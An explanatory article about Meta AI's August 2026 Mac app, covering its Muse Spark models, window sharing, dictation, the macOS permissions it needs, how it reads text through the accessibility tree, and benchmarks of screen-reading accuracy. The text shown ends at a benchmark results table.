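# The Meta AI desktop app for Mac

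## What Meta released in August 2026

On 19 August 2026, Meta released a Mac app for Meta AI, its general chat assistant. It was the assistant's first desktop app, and Meta aimed it mainly at small businesses and social media creators. The assistant answers typed or spoken questions with text, pictures or finished documents. Before the release, people used it in Meta's social apps (Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger), on the meta.ai website, in its own phone app, or through Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses.

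Meta announced the app on Facebook's news page for businesses, in a post about new features for small firms. *Meta AI launches for Mac* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes several passages from the post. Only two of the quoted sentences concern the Mac itself, one about sharing a window with the assistant and the other about dictating text into other programs. The rest are about asking the assistant questions about a business's own accounts, having it draw up documents, and having it repeat tasks on a schedule. Most of what Meta launched that day works just as well without a Mac.

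The app is version 1.0 and is labeled "beta", a term for software its maker does not yet consider finished. It is free, but Meta sells a subscription, Meta One, to people who reach its usage limits. Meta does not offer the app in Apple's App Store (Gruber, 2026), so Mac owners get it from Meta's website.

Meta had published no official system requirements at launch, according to KNTS in *Meta AI gets a Mac app that can see your screen*. The requirements in circulation come from a first inspection of the app, which Hall reported in *Meta AI is now available as a more capable desktop app* on the Apple news site 9to5Mac. He found that it runs on Macs with Apple silicon, Apple's own processors, under macOS 15 or later. This excludes all Macs with Intel processors, even those that can run macOS 15.

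Users need a Meta account to sign in. The launch reports don't specify which accounts the Mac app accepts, but VentureBeat reported in 2025 that the phone app required a Meta account and that people could sign in with an existing Facebook or Instagram profile. Coverage of the Mac app doesn't suggest a looser rule, and its business functions would be of little use to someone with no presence on Facebook or Instagram.

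The Mac app was evidently released outside the United States as well, but no complete list of countries or languages has turned up. Journalists writing for readers in Germany, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates all presented it as something their readers could install. tbreak, for instance, described it as another desktop option for users in the Emirates. Some features may be available in fewer places than the app itself. Meta warns in its App Store listing for the phone app that certain features work only in select countries and languages, and a Mac owner could well install the beta and find some of them missing.

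Early reports conflict on whether Meta plans a Windows version. Kannan (2026), in *Meta AI releases its first desktop app on the Mac*, wrote on 20 August that Meta had announced no plans for one. Thurrott (2026) reported the same day that Meta had confirmed on X that it was working on one, without giving a date. Thurrott is probably right, since that report is based on a specific statement from the company, which Kannan may have missed.

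### Meta AI before the Mac app

Meta AI began as a feature of WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and Facebook. Meta released the first standalone app on 29 April 2025 (MacRumors, *Meta Launches New AI App*, 2025). To make it, Meta converted Meta View, the app that owners of its smart glasses used to manage them, and glasses owners still need the Meta AI app for that purpose.

The 2025 app centred on spoken conversation. Users could also have the assistant make or edit pictures and search the web for product recommendations. It remembered facts about them and used information they had already given Meta, such as their profile and the kinds of posts they liked. VentureBeat described the app in a headline as aimed more at consumers than at productivity or business use. Sixteen months later, Meta was promoting the same assistant to shopkeepers as a way to read their advertising results.

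In May 2026, Meta added more natural voice conversations to the phone app, along with a live mode for asking about whatever the camera is pointed at. In July it added tasks that the assistant repeats without a new request each time. Meta's example was a runner training for a half marathon who gets the week's training plan every Monday morning. The company also introduced a daily briefing based on the user's calendar, slides made on request, and a single place that stores everything the assistant has produced for reuse.

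The business launch in August reused this scheduling feature almost unchanged. According to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI*, one of the prompts Meta suggested was for creators to ask what has worked best on their Instagram account over the past month and request a report every Monday, the same schedule as the running plan.

Meta added new image generation to Meta AI, WhatsApp and Instagram in July but, according to Hall, quickly withdrew one feature that made images from people's public Instagram posts.

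### The Muse Spark models

Meta AI writes its answers with a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. A model that accepts images as well as text is called multimodal. It splits the text into short fragments and the image into small patches, then converts both into numbers. From these it computes a likely next fragment of text, adds it to the answer, and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the model processes the image and the question together, a user can supply a screenshot of a half-finished advertisement and ask why the headline is hard to read.

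Until April 2026, Meta AI ran on a family of models called Llama; the 2025 app used Llama 4. Meta let outsiders download the Llama models and run them on their own machines. It then changed both its staff and its policy. In 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI systems, and put Scale's Alexandr Wang in charge of its AI work. Wang reorganised that work into a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and in July Fortune (2026) described a good deal of friction among the staff.

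The unit's first model, Muse Spark, replaced Llama in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai on 8 April 2026. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta said it had rebuilt its AI systems from the ground up over nine months. It described the model as small and fast by design and said larger ones were in development.

One difference between Muse Spark and its predecessors in Meta AI is access. Meta kept the model to itself apart from a private preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) observed in April that this made it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, although Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

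Muse Spark was also Meta's first reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in steps before answering and can try another approach if the first one fails. Meta's earlier models answered at once. Users control this by choosing between an Instant mode and a Thinking mode. For larger questions, the assistant can also start several subagents, which are parallel runs of the model that each handle one part. In Meta's example of a family trip to Florida, one subagent drafts the itinerary, another compares Orlando with the Keys, and a third looks for things to do with children.

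Meta's more technical post of 8 April, *Introducing Muse Spark*, also lists tool use among the model's abilities. A model with tool use can call on other software during a task, for example to run a search, and continue with the result. The assistant needs this ability to fetch a firm's advertising figures. It was not new in Meta AI, as MacRumors had reported that Llama 4 could search the web in the 2025 app.

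Meta brought Muse Spark to its other products over the following months. On 12 May it announced that it was starting to add the model to Meta AI in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads, and would gradually roll it out to owners of its glasses in the United States and Canada.

Muse Spark 1.1 appeared on 9 July. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* that it was the first version outside developers could build on through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Willison also reported Meta's claim that the model had become much better at calling tools and at computer use, meaning operating a computer by clicking and typing.

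Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, two weeks after the Mac app. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) compares the model's test results with those of version 1.2 and of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta said the new version was better at retaining detailed instructions through a long task and asks for confirmation before taking consequential actions. The company held back the most intensive reasoning setting until it had finished further safety tests. Wang called the model "very competitive with frontier models" in an interview for Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*.

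It is not known which of these versions ran the Mac app on 19 August. Reporters named the model family but not the version. MENA Startup Digest's *Meta Launches Mac App With System-Wide Dictation and Business AI Tools* mentions only "its Muse Spark model". Ben (2026), in *Meta AI landet als eigenständige App auf dem Mac*, referred to Meta's current Muse Spark model and linked to the company's July post, in which Meta named version 1.1 as the model behind the phone app and meta.ai, so 1.1 is the best guess. Version 1.2 is also possible, since it came out at some point before September. Version 1.3 can be ruled out because Meta had yet to release it, and it went first to developers and to Muse Code, Meta's programming assistant.

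If the guess is right, the Mac app used a model that Meta was already promoting for computer use. At launch, though, the app could not click or type in other programs for the user. Hall described its window sharing as "context gathering rather than computer control for now". If the app did use that model, this limit came more from Meta's decisions about the product than from what the model could do.

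Meta's product names are easy to confuse. Meta AI is the assistant, and Muse Spark is the family of models it runs on. Muse is a separate personal agent that Meta announced on 8 September 2026 for jobs such as sending email and finding a good price. Schenck (2026) reported in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that this agent also runs on Muse Spark. It had a Mac version by 18 September, according to reports collected by Tsai (2026) in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse*, so within a month of the August launch, Mac owners could install two Meta assistants that share a family of models.

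### What only the Mac app does

The business features that Meta announced on 19 August depend on connectors, which are user-authorised links that let the assistant fetch data from other accounts or services. Connectors can supply information missing from the language model's training data, such as how many people saw a bakery's Instagram post last Tuesday. The fetched data is added to the model's input with the question, and the model uses it much as it would use text that the user had pasted in. The assistant had already received calendar data in some similar way for July's daily briefing. In August, Meta added sources for businesses: their Facebook and Instagram accounts, their advertising campaigns with Meta, and Google Workspace, Google's office programs for organisations.

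These connectors work on Meta's website and on phones as well as on the desktop, according to a Meta statement quoted by Thurrott and a report by Marketing-Interactive. A firm that uses only Windows computers could therefore open meta.ai in a browser and ask the same questions about its Instagram account. MacRumors' *Meta AI Launches Mac App With Screen Sharing and Dictation* adds that the Google Workspace connector requires a professional Facebook or Instagram account, the type Meta provides for businesses and creators.

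Some of the coverage blurs this division. Axios wrote that "the new features" were also available in the mobile app and on the website, which would suggest that the Mac app had no features of its own. That sentence follows a passage on business accounts and Google Workspace, and it is correct for those. Engadget's *Meta AI now has a dedicated desktop app for Mac* reported that the Mac app has a few capabilities that the website and the phone app lack. The Next Web's *Meta launched a Mac app to put its AI to work* was about right to call the connections to business data, rather than the app itself, "the bigger change".

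KNTS listed two functions as exclusive to the desktop. Window sharing lets the user attach one open window to a conversation. The assistant then receives a screenshot of the window and the text visible in it, if the user has granted the necessary macOS permissions. Dictation lets the user hold down a key combination and speak, and the words appear in whichever program is in use, even if the task doesn't involve the assistant.

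Window sharing is the less novel of the two features in what it lets the model do. Muse Spark had accepted pictures since April, so phone users could already photograph a screen and ask about it. The Mac app makes the photo unnecessary and supplies the window's text as well as its image. Dictation has no counterpart in the 2025 app, where people used speech to talk to Meta AI. On the Mac, they can also use it to write an email in Apple's Mail.

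## How the Mac program works, and how dictation works

The Mac app takes up 16 MB once installed, according to Hall, whose inspection is the fullest public account of how Meta built the app. He found that it uses AppKit and SwiftUI for its outer shell and WebKit for the richer content in conversations.

AppKit and SwiftUI are Apple's toolkits for building Mac programs. AppKit, the older one, supplies windows, menus and buttons that behave the same way in every program that uses them. With SwiftUI, which Apple introduced in 2019, the developer describes what a window should contain and the system draws it. Any Mac program can also show web content in its windows using WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. WebKit is part of macOS, so developers don't need to include a copy in their programs.

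Reviewers call the app "native", which has two meanings here. One is that Meta compiled the program for Apple silicon, so the Mac doesn't have to translate it from Intel code. The other is that its interface uses Apple's toolkits. The usual alternative to those toolkits is Electron, which turns a website's code into a desktop program by packaging it with a complete copy of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Electron saves developers work because largely the same code runs on Macs, Windows and Linux, but the browser usually brings the program to well over 100 MB.

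Meta's app is 16 MB, far too small to contain a browser, so Hall was clearly right to rule out Electron. He also ruled out a repackaged iPad app. The Next Web reported that he had ruled out a repackaged web app as well, but he hadn't.

The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus took the opposite view in *Megjött a Meta AI appja a Macre, de köszönöm nem kérem* ("The Meta AI app has arrived on the Mac, but no thank you"), saying that the app in practice repackages the service's website. The app's small size doesn't refute this, because a program that only showed meta.ai through WebKit could be just as small. Its functions are better evidence, because a web page can't appear over other programs at a keystroke or type words into Mail. Meta must have written those parts as Mac software. Gruber (2026), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, also found a proper Settings window, which is his quick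 test of whether a program belongs on the Mac. Many web-based programs instead put their settings on a page inside the main window.

PCWPlus may well be right about the conversation, where users spend most of their time, but it is wrong about the rest of the program.

### Why Meta distributes the app itself

Every program in the Mac App Store must run in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that macOS enforces while the program is open. A sandboxed program keeps its data in a private folder called a container. To use the internet, the microphone or the user's documents, it needs the matching entitlement, a declaration built into the program that Apple can check before accepting it into the store. The program can open a file the user picks, but it can't freely access the rest of the disk, and it generally can't read or operate another program's interface.

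That last restriction is a serious obstacle for an assistant that reads text in other programs' windows and types into them. Gruber pointed out that the ChatGPT and Claude apps aren't in the Mac App Store either. He inferred that such apps do too much outside the sandbox and probably also use functions for which the store requires special entitlements. Meta doesn't seem to have given its own reason. Gruber's inference fits what the app does, although companies also have other motives for avoiding the store, such as releasing updates without waiting for Apple's review.

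macOS still offers some protection for programs installed from outside the App Store. One setting allows only programs from the store or from "identified developers", who have registered with Apple and sign their programs with a certificate it issues. The signature lets macOS check who made a program and whether anyone has altered it since. Developers also submit their programs to Apple for notarisation, an automated scan for malware. The launch reports don't discuss Meta's signature, but Meta almost certainly signed the app and had it notarised, because macOS would otherwise have blocked it the first time a reviewer opened it.

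Neither signing nor notarisation confines the program. A signed and notarised program without a sandbox can read most of what its user can read, except in places that macOS protects separately. Apple has recently expanded these protections. According to the macOS 27 release notes, quoted by Tsai (2026), the system now refuses by default, instead of asking the user, when a program tries to open another developer's containers. A developer quoted by Tsai in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* found by accident that macOS 27 also protects the data folders of certain programs that have no sandbox, including Firefox. The same copy of Meta's app can therefore access somewhat less on macOS 27 than on macOS 15.

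### The Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions

macOS also reserves some abilities for programs that have the user's explicit consent, whether or not they run in a sandbox. Window sharing needs two of these permissions, Screen Recording and Accessibility.

The Screen Recording permission lets a program capture what other programs show on the screen. Apple now calls it Screen & System Audio Recording, because it can also cover the sound the Mac plays. macOS shows a dialog where the user can click Allow, according to Apple's *Allow apps to use screen and audio recording*. The user can withdraw the permission later by turning off the program's switch in System Settings, under Privacy & Security. Apple's *Control access to screen and system audio recording on Mac* says users can also let a program record only audio, but it describes no way to limit a program to certain windows.

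macOS does have a narrower method. A program can call up a window picker that belongs to the system, the user clicks on a window, and macOS passes on only that window. For programs that go around the picker, Apple added a warning in macOS 15. In the wording reported in MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* (2024), such a program wants to "bypass the system private window picker and directly access your screen and audio". Meta's app requires the full permission, so it evidently doesn't rely on the picker alone.

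Apple repeated the warning every week in test versions of macOS 15, then changed this to once a month after complaints. *Sequoia Screen Recording Prompts and the Persistent Content Capture Entitlement* (Tsai, 2024) quotes a Mac developer who mocked Apple for showing several dialogs for the same permission. According to Apple's *macOS 15.1 Release Notes*, that update shows people fewer dialogs for programs they use regularly, once they have accepted the risk. The change covers programs that use older capture methods, and it isn't known whether Meta's app uses them.

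macOS also shows a purple dot in Control Center, the panel of quick settings, while a program records system audio or takes screenshots, according to the security company Proofpoint's *Screen Recording Policy*. The dot is presumably easy to miss when a program takes a single screenshot.

The Accessibility permission comes from the Mac's support for screen readers, which read buttons, menus and text aloud to blind users. To make this possible, Mac programs describe these elements to the system in a structured form. A program with the permission can read these descriptions in other programs, and can also press their buttons, choose from their menus and fill in their text fields.

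A program with both permissions can evidently operate another program while the user looks at a still image. The developer of Default Folder X, a utility that adds navigation controls to other programs' Open and Save dialogs, describes an example in a post on the Apple Developer Forums. The utility sometimes has to open a menu in the other program's dialog, so it takes a screenshot of the dialog and displays it in front while it works on the real one behind. It does this for a harmless reason, to avoid a distracting flicker of menus.

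The macOS Accessibility permission can also let an assistant read more. Google's *Gemini for macOS* explains that the assistant normally uses what is visible in the front window, but with the permission it can read full web pages and all the files in a shared folder. macOS grants Meta the same permission, so Meta's narrower limit, the visible text, is its own choice.

Granting Accessibility permission takes a little more effort than clicking Allow. When a program first tries to get access, according to Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*, the Mac shows an alert with a Deny button and another that opens System Settings, where the user must turn on a switch. Turning the switch off withdraws the permission. Apple advises users to grant it only to programs they know and trust, because it also gives the program access to their contacts, calendar and other information, which then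 falls under the developer's privacy policy instead of Apple's.

Employers can grant the permission centrally on the Macs they manage. However, a developer complained in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, a post on Apple's forum, that macOS 27 users can now revoke it even where their employer has granted it. Apple has also stopped programs from directly accessing the database that stores these permissions.

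A user who grants both permissions to share a single spreadsheet makes the app technically able to capture anything on the screen and to read or operate other programs while it is running. Only Meta's own code restricts it to the window the user picked. People who rarely share windows can turn the permissions off between uses, but they have to return to System Settings to turn them back on. Reviewers mention the two permissions only in connection with window sharing, so ordinary typed questions should work without them.

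### The composer, the sidebar and the thinking modes

Pressing Option-Space opens a small text box, which Meta calls Quick Invoke, over whatever program is in use, so the user can type a question without switching to the app's main window. The same keys normally type a non-breaking space, a character that keeps two words on the same line, so the shortcut only interferes with the work of people who need that character. Users can also hide the app's icon from the Dock, the row of icons at the edge of the screen, and open the assistant with the shortcut alone.

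According to Hall, the main window's sidebar has sections for media, "Artifacts", scheduled tasks, past conversations and personalisation ("About Me"). The Artifacts section probably corresponds to the store of finished work that Meta added to the assistant in July. Users can also attach files and generate media from the main window.

Users can also switch among thinking modes, although Hall doesn't name the ones on the Mac. They probably include at least Instant and Thinking, since Meta AI already had both. In April, Meta also described a Contemplating mode, which uses parallel subagents for harder tasks. It scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions. Slower modes use more computing power per answer. According to iClarified's *Meta Launches Meta AI Mac App With Window Sharing and Dictation* (2026), Meta One's extra usage is meant for compute-intensive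 work, so people who often use the slower modes could plausibly reach the free limits.

### Dictation step by step

To dictate, the user clicks where the text should go and holds down the shortcut. The first reports didn't specify the keys, but Hall reported in *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe for real-time voice dictation on Mac* that it was the Fn key by 1 September. Meta released Muse Voice Transcribe that day, and the speech model already powered dictation in the Mac app. Meta hasn't disclosed which speech system the app used at launch.

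While the user holds the key, the app records from the microphone. This requires a third permission because macOS lets users choose which programs can use the microphone, as Apple's *Allow use of the microphone and audio input* explains.

The model then turns the sound into words while the person is still talking. According to DataNorth AI's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe*, the audio arrives in short chunks, and after each chunk the model either writes the next word or waits for more sound. Waiting improves accuracy but delays the text. If someone dictates that a sale ends on the fifteenth, for example, the first syllable could also be the start of "fifth" or "fiftieth", and a fraction of a second more audio settles which word it is. Meta used reinforcement learning, rewarding accuracy and speed together, instead of setting a fixed waiting time, so the model waits longer only for difficult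 words. Meta calls this "adaptive delay".

Meta trained the model on more than 70 languages and had validated 25 of them at launch. Users can switch languages mid-sentence. The model can also tell more than 20 speakers apart and handle recordings of over an hour, which is useful for meetings but of little use for dictating an email.

Finally, the app inserts the words into the active program, which Hall says can even be a code editor. The method isn't documented, but it probably depends on the Accessibility permission too. TranscribeLocal, a small dictation program, uses that permission to type into the active window. Its *Support* page lists text not appearing after transcription as a common problem and tells users to check the permission. Someone who turns off Accessibility to limit window sharing may therefore lose Meta's dictation as well.

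#### Where the transcription happens

Meta hasn't said whether the Mac or a Meta server turns the speech into text. In *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe for real-time dictation on Mac*, KNTS found nothing in the launch announcement about local processing or how long transcripts from the app remain available.

Indirect evidence suggests that the Mac app sends dictation to a server. At 16 MB, the app is too small to contain a speech model that covers 25 languages, although it could download one later. Meta documents on-device dictation for its Quest headsets, telling users to download a model for each language they want to use offline, but the reports on the Mac app mention no such download. The separate Muse program for the Mac sends dictation to a transcription server, according to a security report quoted by Tsai. Until Meta clarifies the matter, it is safest to assume that everything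 dictated into the Mac app leaves the computer.

#### Which errors matter

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate. A tester compares the transcript with a correct version and counts the words that the system replaced (S), left out (D, for deletions) or added (I, for insertions). The tester then divides the total by the number of words in the correct version (N):

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

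DataNorth AI gives an error rate of 3.1% for Muse Voice Transcribe, compared with 3.4% for Cartesia's competing model, Ink-2. At 3.1%, a dictated email of 200 words would contain about six mistakes, though KNTS cautioned that the rate will vary with accent, language and background noise. Meta's model also finishes sooner, 0.16 seconds after the speaker stops, compared with 0.43 for Ink-2. On 1 September it ranked first among streaming models on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm.

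The measure counts every wrong word equally, but some errors matter much more than others. A reader will barely notice "a" in place of "the", but if the system writes "fifty" for "fifteen" in a message about a daily advertising budget, the sentence still looks fine and the client may spend more than three times the intended amount. Names are difficult because many sound alike and have several spellings, and a small firm's name may never have appeared in the training data.

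Meta's model has a partial remedy called biasing. Software that uses the model can supply a list of likely words, such as customers' names or technical terms, and the model becomes more likely to choose them when the sound is ambiguous. The reports don't describe a way for users to enter such a list in the Mac app.

Code is even harder to dictate, because speech leaves out much of what a programmer types. A person who says "get user name" might want getUserName or get_user_name, and the wrong one can stop a program from working. Testers often ignore capitals and punctuation when they compute the error rate, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can transcribe code accurately. Dictation is better suited to describing a change in plain words to a coding assistant such as Muse Code, which also uses the new speech model. The assistant can often work out what the programmer meant despite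 a small mistake.

#### Compared with Apple's dictation

macOS has its own dictation, which also works across programs. The most obvious difference is the shortcut. As shown in Apple's *Dictate messages and documents on Mac*, the user starts it with a chosen shortcut, such as pressing Fn twice, and can define another, for example Option-Z. Meta's users hold Fn for as long as they speak, which suits a quick reply better than a long letter. Anyone who keeps both will have the same key starting two different systems, unless they change Apple's shortcut.

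Apple's dictation is the safer choice for a confidential letter because it is part of macOS, so the user doesn't have to give another company access to the microphone or other programs. On Macs with Apple silicon, it can also transcribe many languages on the computer, without an internet connection. Meta's model may be more accurate, especially for people who mix languages, but there seems to be no published test of the two on the same recordings.

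## What happens when a window is shared

When a user attaches an open window to a conversation, the app sends the window's visible text and a screenshot to the Muse Spark model with the next question. The answer appears in the conversation as usual. For example, a café owner can attach a half-written menu and ask which descriptions are too long.

The assistant can suggest a shorter menu description, but the owner has to enter it because the app can't control the computer, as Lojo (2026) notes in *Meta AI Mac App Adds Screen Sharing, Business Tools*. In the announcement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta promises only "tailored advice to the work in front of you".

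### How much the app captures

The evidence best supports the view that when a user shares a window, the app takes a single screenshot on request. The word "sharing" is a little misleading, because people in a video call see a shared window live. Meta's phrase, "share a window during a session", could also describe a live view, and The Next Web wrote at one point that the app can watch a window. But Hall found that the app captures a screenshot "for the next question", and The Next Web's fuller description agrees, as do those of Lojo and KNTS. These three add little independent support, since all of them cite Hall's inspection for other details of the app. Nobody who described the steps reported a continuous recording.

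Meta hasn't said whether the app takes a new screenshot for each follow-up question or keeps using the first one until the user attaches the window again. Someone who edits a menu in the window should probably attach the window again before asking "is it better now?"

Accounts also differ on how much of the screen the user can share. Engadget wrote that users can share part of their screen, which may be a loose way of describing a window. *Meta AI lanza su app para Mac con una función que preocupa* (Miranda, 2026) describes one function that captures part of the screen from the small box that opens with Option-Space, and another that analyses a window inside a conversation. Meta's app could have both. Raycast, a program for launching apps and commands on the Mac, has separate commands for the window in front, a selected area and the entire screen, according to its *Screen Awareness* page.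 The evidence that Meta's app can share whole windows is much better than the evidence that it can share selected areas.

A whole window often contains more than the user has in mind. A browser window can show the titles of other tabs along with the page, and an email window usually lists other messages beside the open one. Raycast warns its users that a capture can include anything visible in the window. It also shows them a card that lists what it captured, such as the screenshot, the text and any selected passage. The reports on Meta's app don't mention a similar card, so its users may have to check the window themselves before they attach it. (What Meta may do with a capture afterwards is a matter for its privacy terms, which a later section covers.)

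### The accessibility tree

A program can get the text in another program's window by taking a picture and trying to recognise the letters, or by requesting the text from macOS. Meta's app almost certainly requests the text, because it requires the Accessibility permission for window sharing, and a program that worked only from pictures wouldn't need it. According to Raycast, macOS 27 calls this permission Device Control and Data Access.

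macOS supplies the accessibility tree, the structured description of a window that screen readers use. Each element in the tree branches into the elements inside it. A spreadsheet window, for example, might contain a toolbar and a table, with rows inside the table and cells inside each row. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of computer-using AI systems, explains that each point in the tree holds information about one element of the interface. On a Mac, this typically includes the element's role (AXButton for a button, AXTextField for a text field), its text or value, and its position on the screen.

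The tree is compact. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a web form box labelled "Total Weight (kg)". The page needs more than 100 lines of code to produce the box, mostly for decoration and nesting, while the browser's accessibility tree describes it in a few lines. Shorter input takes less processing and contains less irrelevant material that could confuse the model.

The tree also gives exact characters. If an invoice number contains the letter O next to a zero, the two may look identical in a screenshot, but the computer stores and passes them on as different characters. This matters more for a decimal point in a price list, which may be hard to see in a screenshot if the font is small.

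Even so, a program can't simply hand the whole tree to a model. *Tactile* (2026), which describes software that lets AI systems operate a computer mainly through this kind of data, notes that a program may expose hundreds or thousands of elements, many of them decorative, redundant or outside the visible area. *ScaleCUA* (2025) sets out one way to clean up a Mac window:

1. The software finds the active window and goes through every element in its tree.
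2. It converts each element's position into screen pixels.
3. It keeps the elements that a user can operate, such as buttons and text fields, and discards any whose width or height is two pixels or less.
4. It removes elements whose text, description and value are all empty or only punctuation, and merges overlapping labels with the controls they belong to.

*ScaleCUA* collected data for training models to click, so its software concentrated on buttons and fields. An assistant that answers questions about a document would need to keep the paragraphs too. Meta hasn't published its method. Hall and KNTS both write that the app reads the "visible text", which suggests that it leaves out elements beyond the edge of the window. Such trimming can remove something the user later asks about, a risk *Tactile* acknowledges in its own design.

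### Where the text is missing

How complete the tree is depends on the program that supplies it. *Screen2AX* (Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues, 2025) found that only 33% of the macOS applications it examined offered full accessibility support. *ScaleCUA* reports that even Apple's own System Settings draws some controls in a way that leaves them out of the tree, so the researchers had to find them in a screenshot with a separate image-recognition program.

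OpenAI's Appshots feature gives a more practical idea of which programs cause trouble. OpenAI's *Codex app* describes it as sending the front Mac window to Codex, the company's coding assistant, "with a screenshot and available text". Meta's window sharing also uses a screenshot and text, and needs the same two permissions. Vaughan (2026), in *Appshots*, reports that Safari, Mail and most native Mac programs provide plenty of structured text, while programs built with Electron vary in how much they provide. Design tools such as Figma draw their whole workspace as graphics and often provide little more than the window's title.

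Google's web apps are another weak point. Codex sometimes gets only the visible screenshot from Google Docs or Gmail, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI Appshots turn any Mac window into context for Codex*. Meta's app may handle these pages better or worse, but it depends on the same tree. This is awkward for a product aimed at small businesses, many of which write in Google Docs. They can connect Google Workspace to Meta AI instead of sharing the window.

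Measurements on phones suggest that developers often neglect the descriptions of individual controls. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of Android screens that researchers use to train AI agents. In the newer collection, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. For input controls, such as boxes to type in, the figure was 73%, or 69% if the grey hint text inside the box counts as a name. These figures are upper limits because they may include decorative images, which need no description. Android figures don't transfer directly to the Mac, but the cause is the same on both systems. Developers have to fill in the descriptions, and sighted users never notice when they are missing.

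### What the screenshot adds

The screenshot shows much of what the tree lacks, including photos, colours and the layout of the page. For a chart of an Instagram account's daily reach, the tree may contain only a title and a few labels, while the screenshot shows the line dropping sharply on Tuesday. The model can describe the drop, but it has to estimate the numbers from the height of the line.

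Small text is the main weakness of a screenshot. Software often shrinks the image before a model processes it, since larger images take more computing. A large, sharp display can be 5,120 pixels wide. Reducing its screenshot to a width of 1,024 pixels shrinks a character 20 pixels tall to four, which is too few to tell an 8 from a 6 reliably. *RankGround* (2026) notes that buttons and icons also often occupy only a few pixels after resizing. Meta hasn't disclosed the size at which its app sends screenshots.

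How much the picture helps depends on the question. In *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, 75 everyday tasks in 25 Android apps. Each model attempted every task twice, once with only the text of the screen and once with a screenshot as well. The screenshot raised the success rate only marginally. Both models are old, however, and the tasks involved operating apps rather than judging how something looked. The text alone would be nearly useless for answering a shop owner who asks whether an ad's headline stands out against the photo.

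Zhang and colleagues also note that a phone's text tree can include hidden elements and omit visible ones. When an app has both sources, each can fill gaps in the other, but neither provides information that isn't in the window.

### A spreadsheet with 200 rows

Suppose a shop owner has a spreadsheet of 200 orders, one per row, with the largest at the top. The window has room for 40 rows. The owner shares the window and asks for total sales.

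The 40 visible orders add up to $2,600. The 160 orders further down are smaller but total $7,150, so the correct answer is $9,750. A model that reads and adds all 40 visible amounts correctly will still answer $2,600, or 27% of the real figure. Checking the answer against the screen won't reveal the error, because every amount the model used appears there. The model can't extrapolate from the visible rows either. There are five times as many orders as visible rows, but five times $2,600 is $13,000, which is far too high because the largest orders come first.

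A good answer would point out that the list seems to continue and that the sum is partial. The model may have clues, such as a half-visible last row or a heading that mentions 200 orders. The scroll bar would be the most obvious clue, but macOS normally hides it from trackpad users until they scroll. If the window ends right after row 40, the top of a list of 200 orders can look exactly like a list of 40.

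The owner can get around this by selecting the column of amounts before sharing. Excel, Google Sheets and Apple's Numbers all show the sum of the selected cells at the bottom of the window, so the capture will include the full total. (If the column already ends in a total, the program adds that in too and displays $19,500.) Attaching the file, which Hall says the Mac app allows, is usually better because the model can then work with all 200 rows.

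Appshots, a rival tool in OpenAI's Codex for Mac, can include text beyond the visible area, but only when the program being captured exposes it, according to iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI adds Appshots to Codex for Mac so you can show context*. This would help with a long email. It is less certain to help with a spreadsheet, because many programs save memory by preparing only the rows near the visible ones, and may expose only those.

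A similar error occurs when content changes after the app takes the screenshot. If the owner shares a page of advertising results that shows $40 spent, and the figure rises to $55 while the model is writing its answer, the answer will still refer to $40. The tree can also lag behind the screen. *Tactile* lists stale data among the known faults of such trees. The model could then receive text that gives one figure and a picture that shows another.

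### How accurately models read screens

Researchers have tested how well AI models handle screenshots, but they haven't tested Meta's Mac app. In most of these tests, a model has to locate an item on the screen, because developers want agents that can click on things. This is slightly different from what the app's users need. Vaughan, writing in August 2026, found no published accuracy figures for either the text or the screenshots from Appshots, the most similar product.

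Two common tests are ScreenSpot-V2 and ScreenSpot-Pro. The model gets a screenshot and a short instruction identifying a target, and replies with the position where it would click (*GUI-Libra*, 2026). The answer counts as correct if that point falls inside a box that the researchers drew around the target. ScreenSpot-V2 has 1,269 tasks, mostly on screens of ordinary resolution. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,555 harder tasks, which use crowded professional programs on displays of up to 5,120 by 2,880 pixels.

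Scores on the harder test rose quickly last winter. In December, the *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) reported 67.9% for its model MAI-UI-32B, or 73.5% when the model could zoom in. Two months later, *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) reported 72.9% for another model, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, and 80.3% when it chose a rough area and then examined an enlarged crop. Zooming added 5.6 points in one case and 7.4 in the other, so a fair number of the original errors came from small details.

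Users of the Mac app can do something similar by enlarging the text before sharing a window, but in a spreadsheet this leaves fewer rows visible, which makes the other problem worse.

*PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent test. It has 1,500 pairs of screenshots and instructions, all at 1,024 by 768 pixels, in three sets of 500. The first covers the parts of a spreadsheet, the second covers words, characters and passages in documents, and the third covers the icons, labels and controls of 100 professional programs. For most tasks, the model had to name a point inside the target. For others, it had to draw a box that covered at least 90% of the target without including too much else. The main results don't include any model from Meta.

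| Model | Spreadsheets | Text | Professional programs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.8% | 63.2% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
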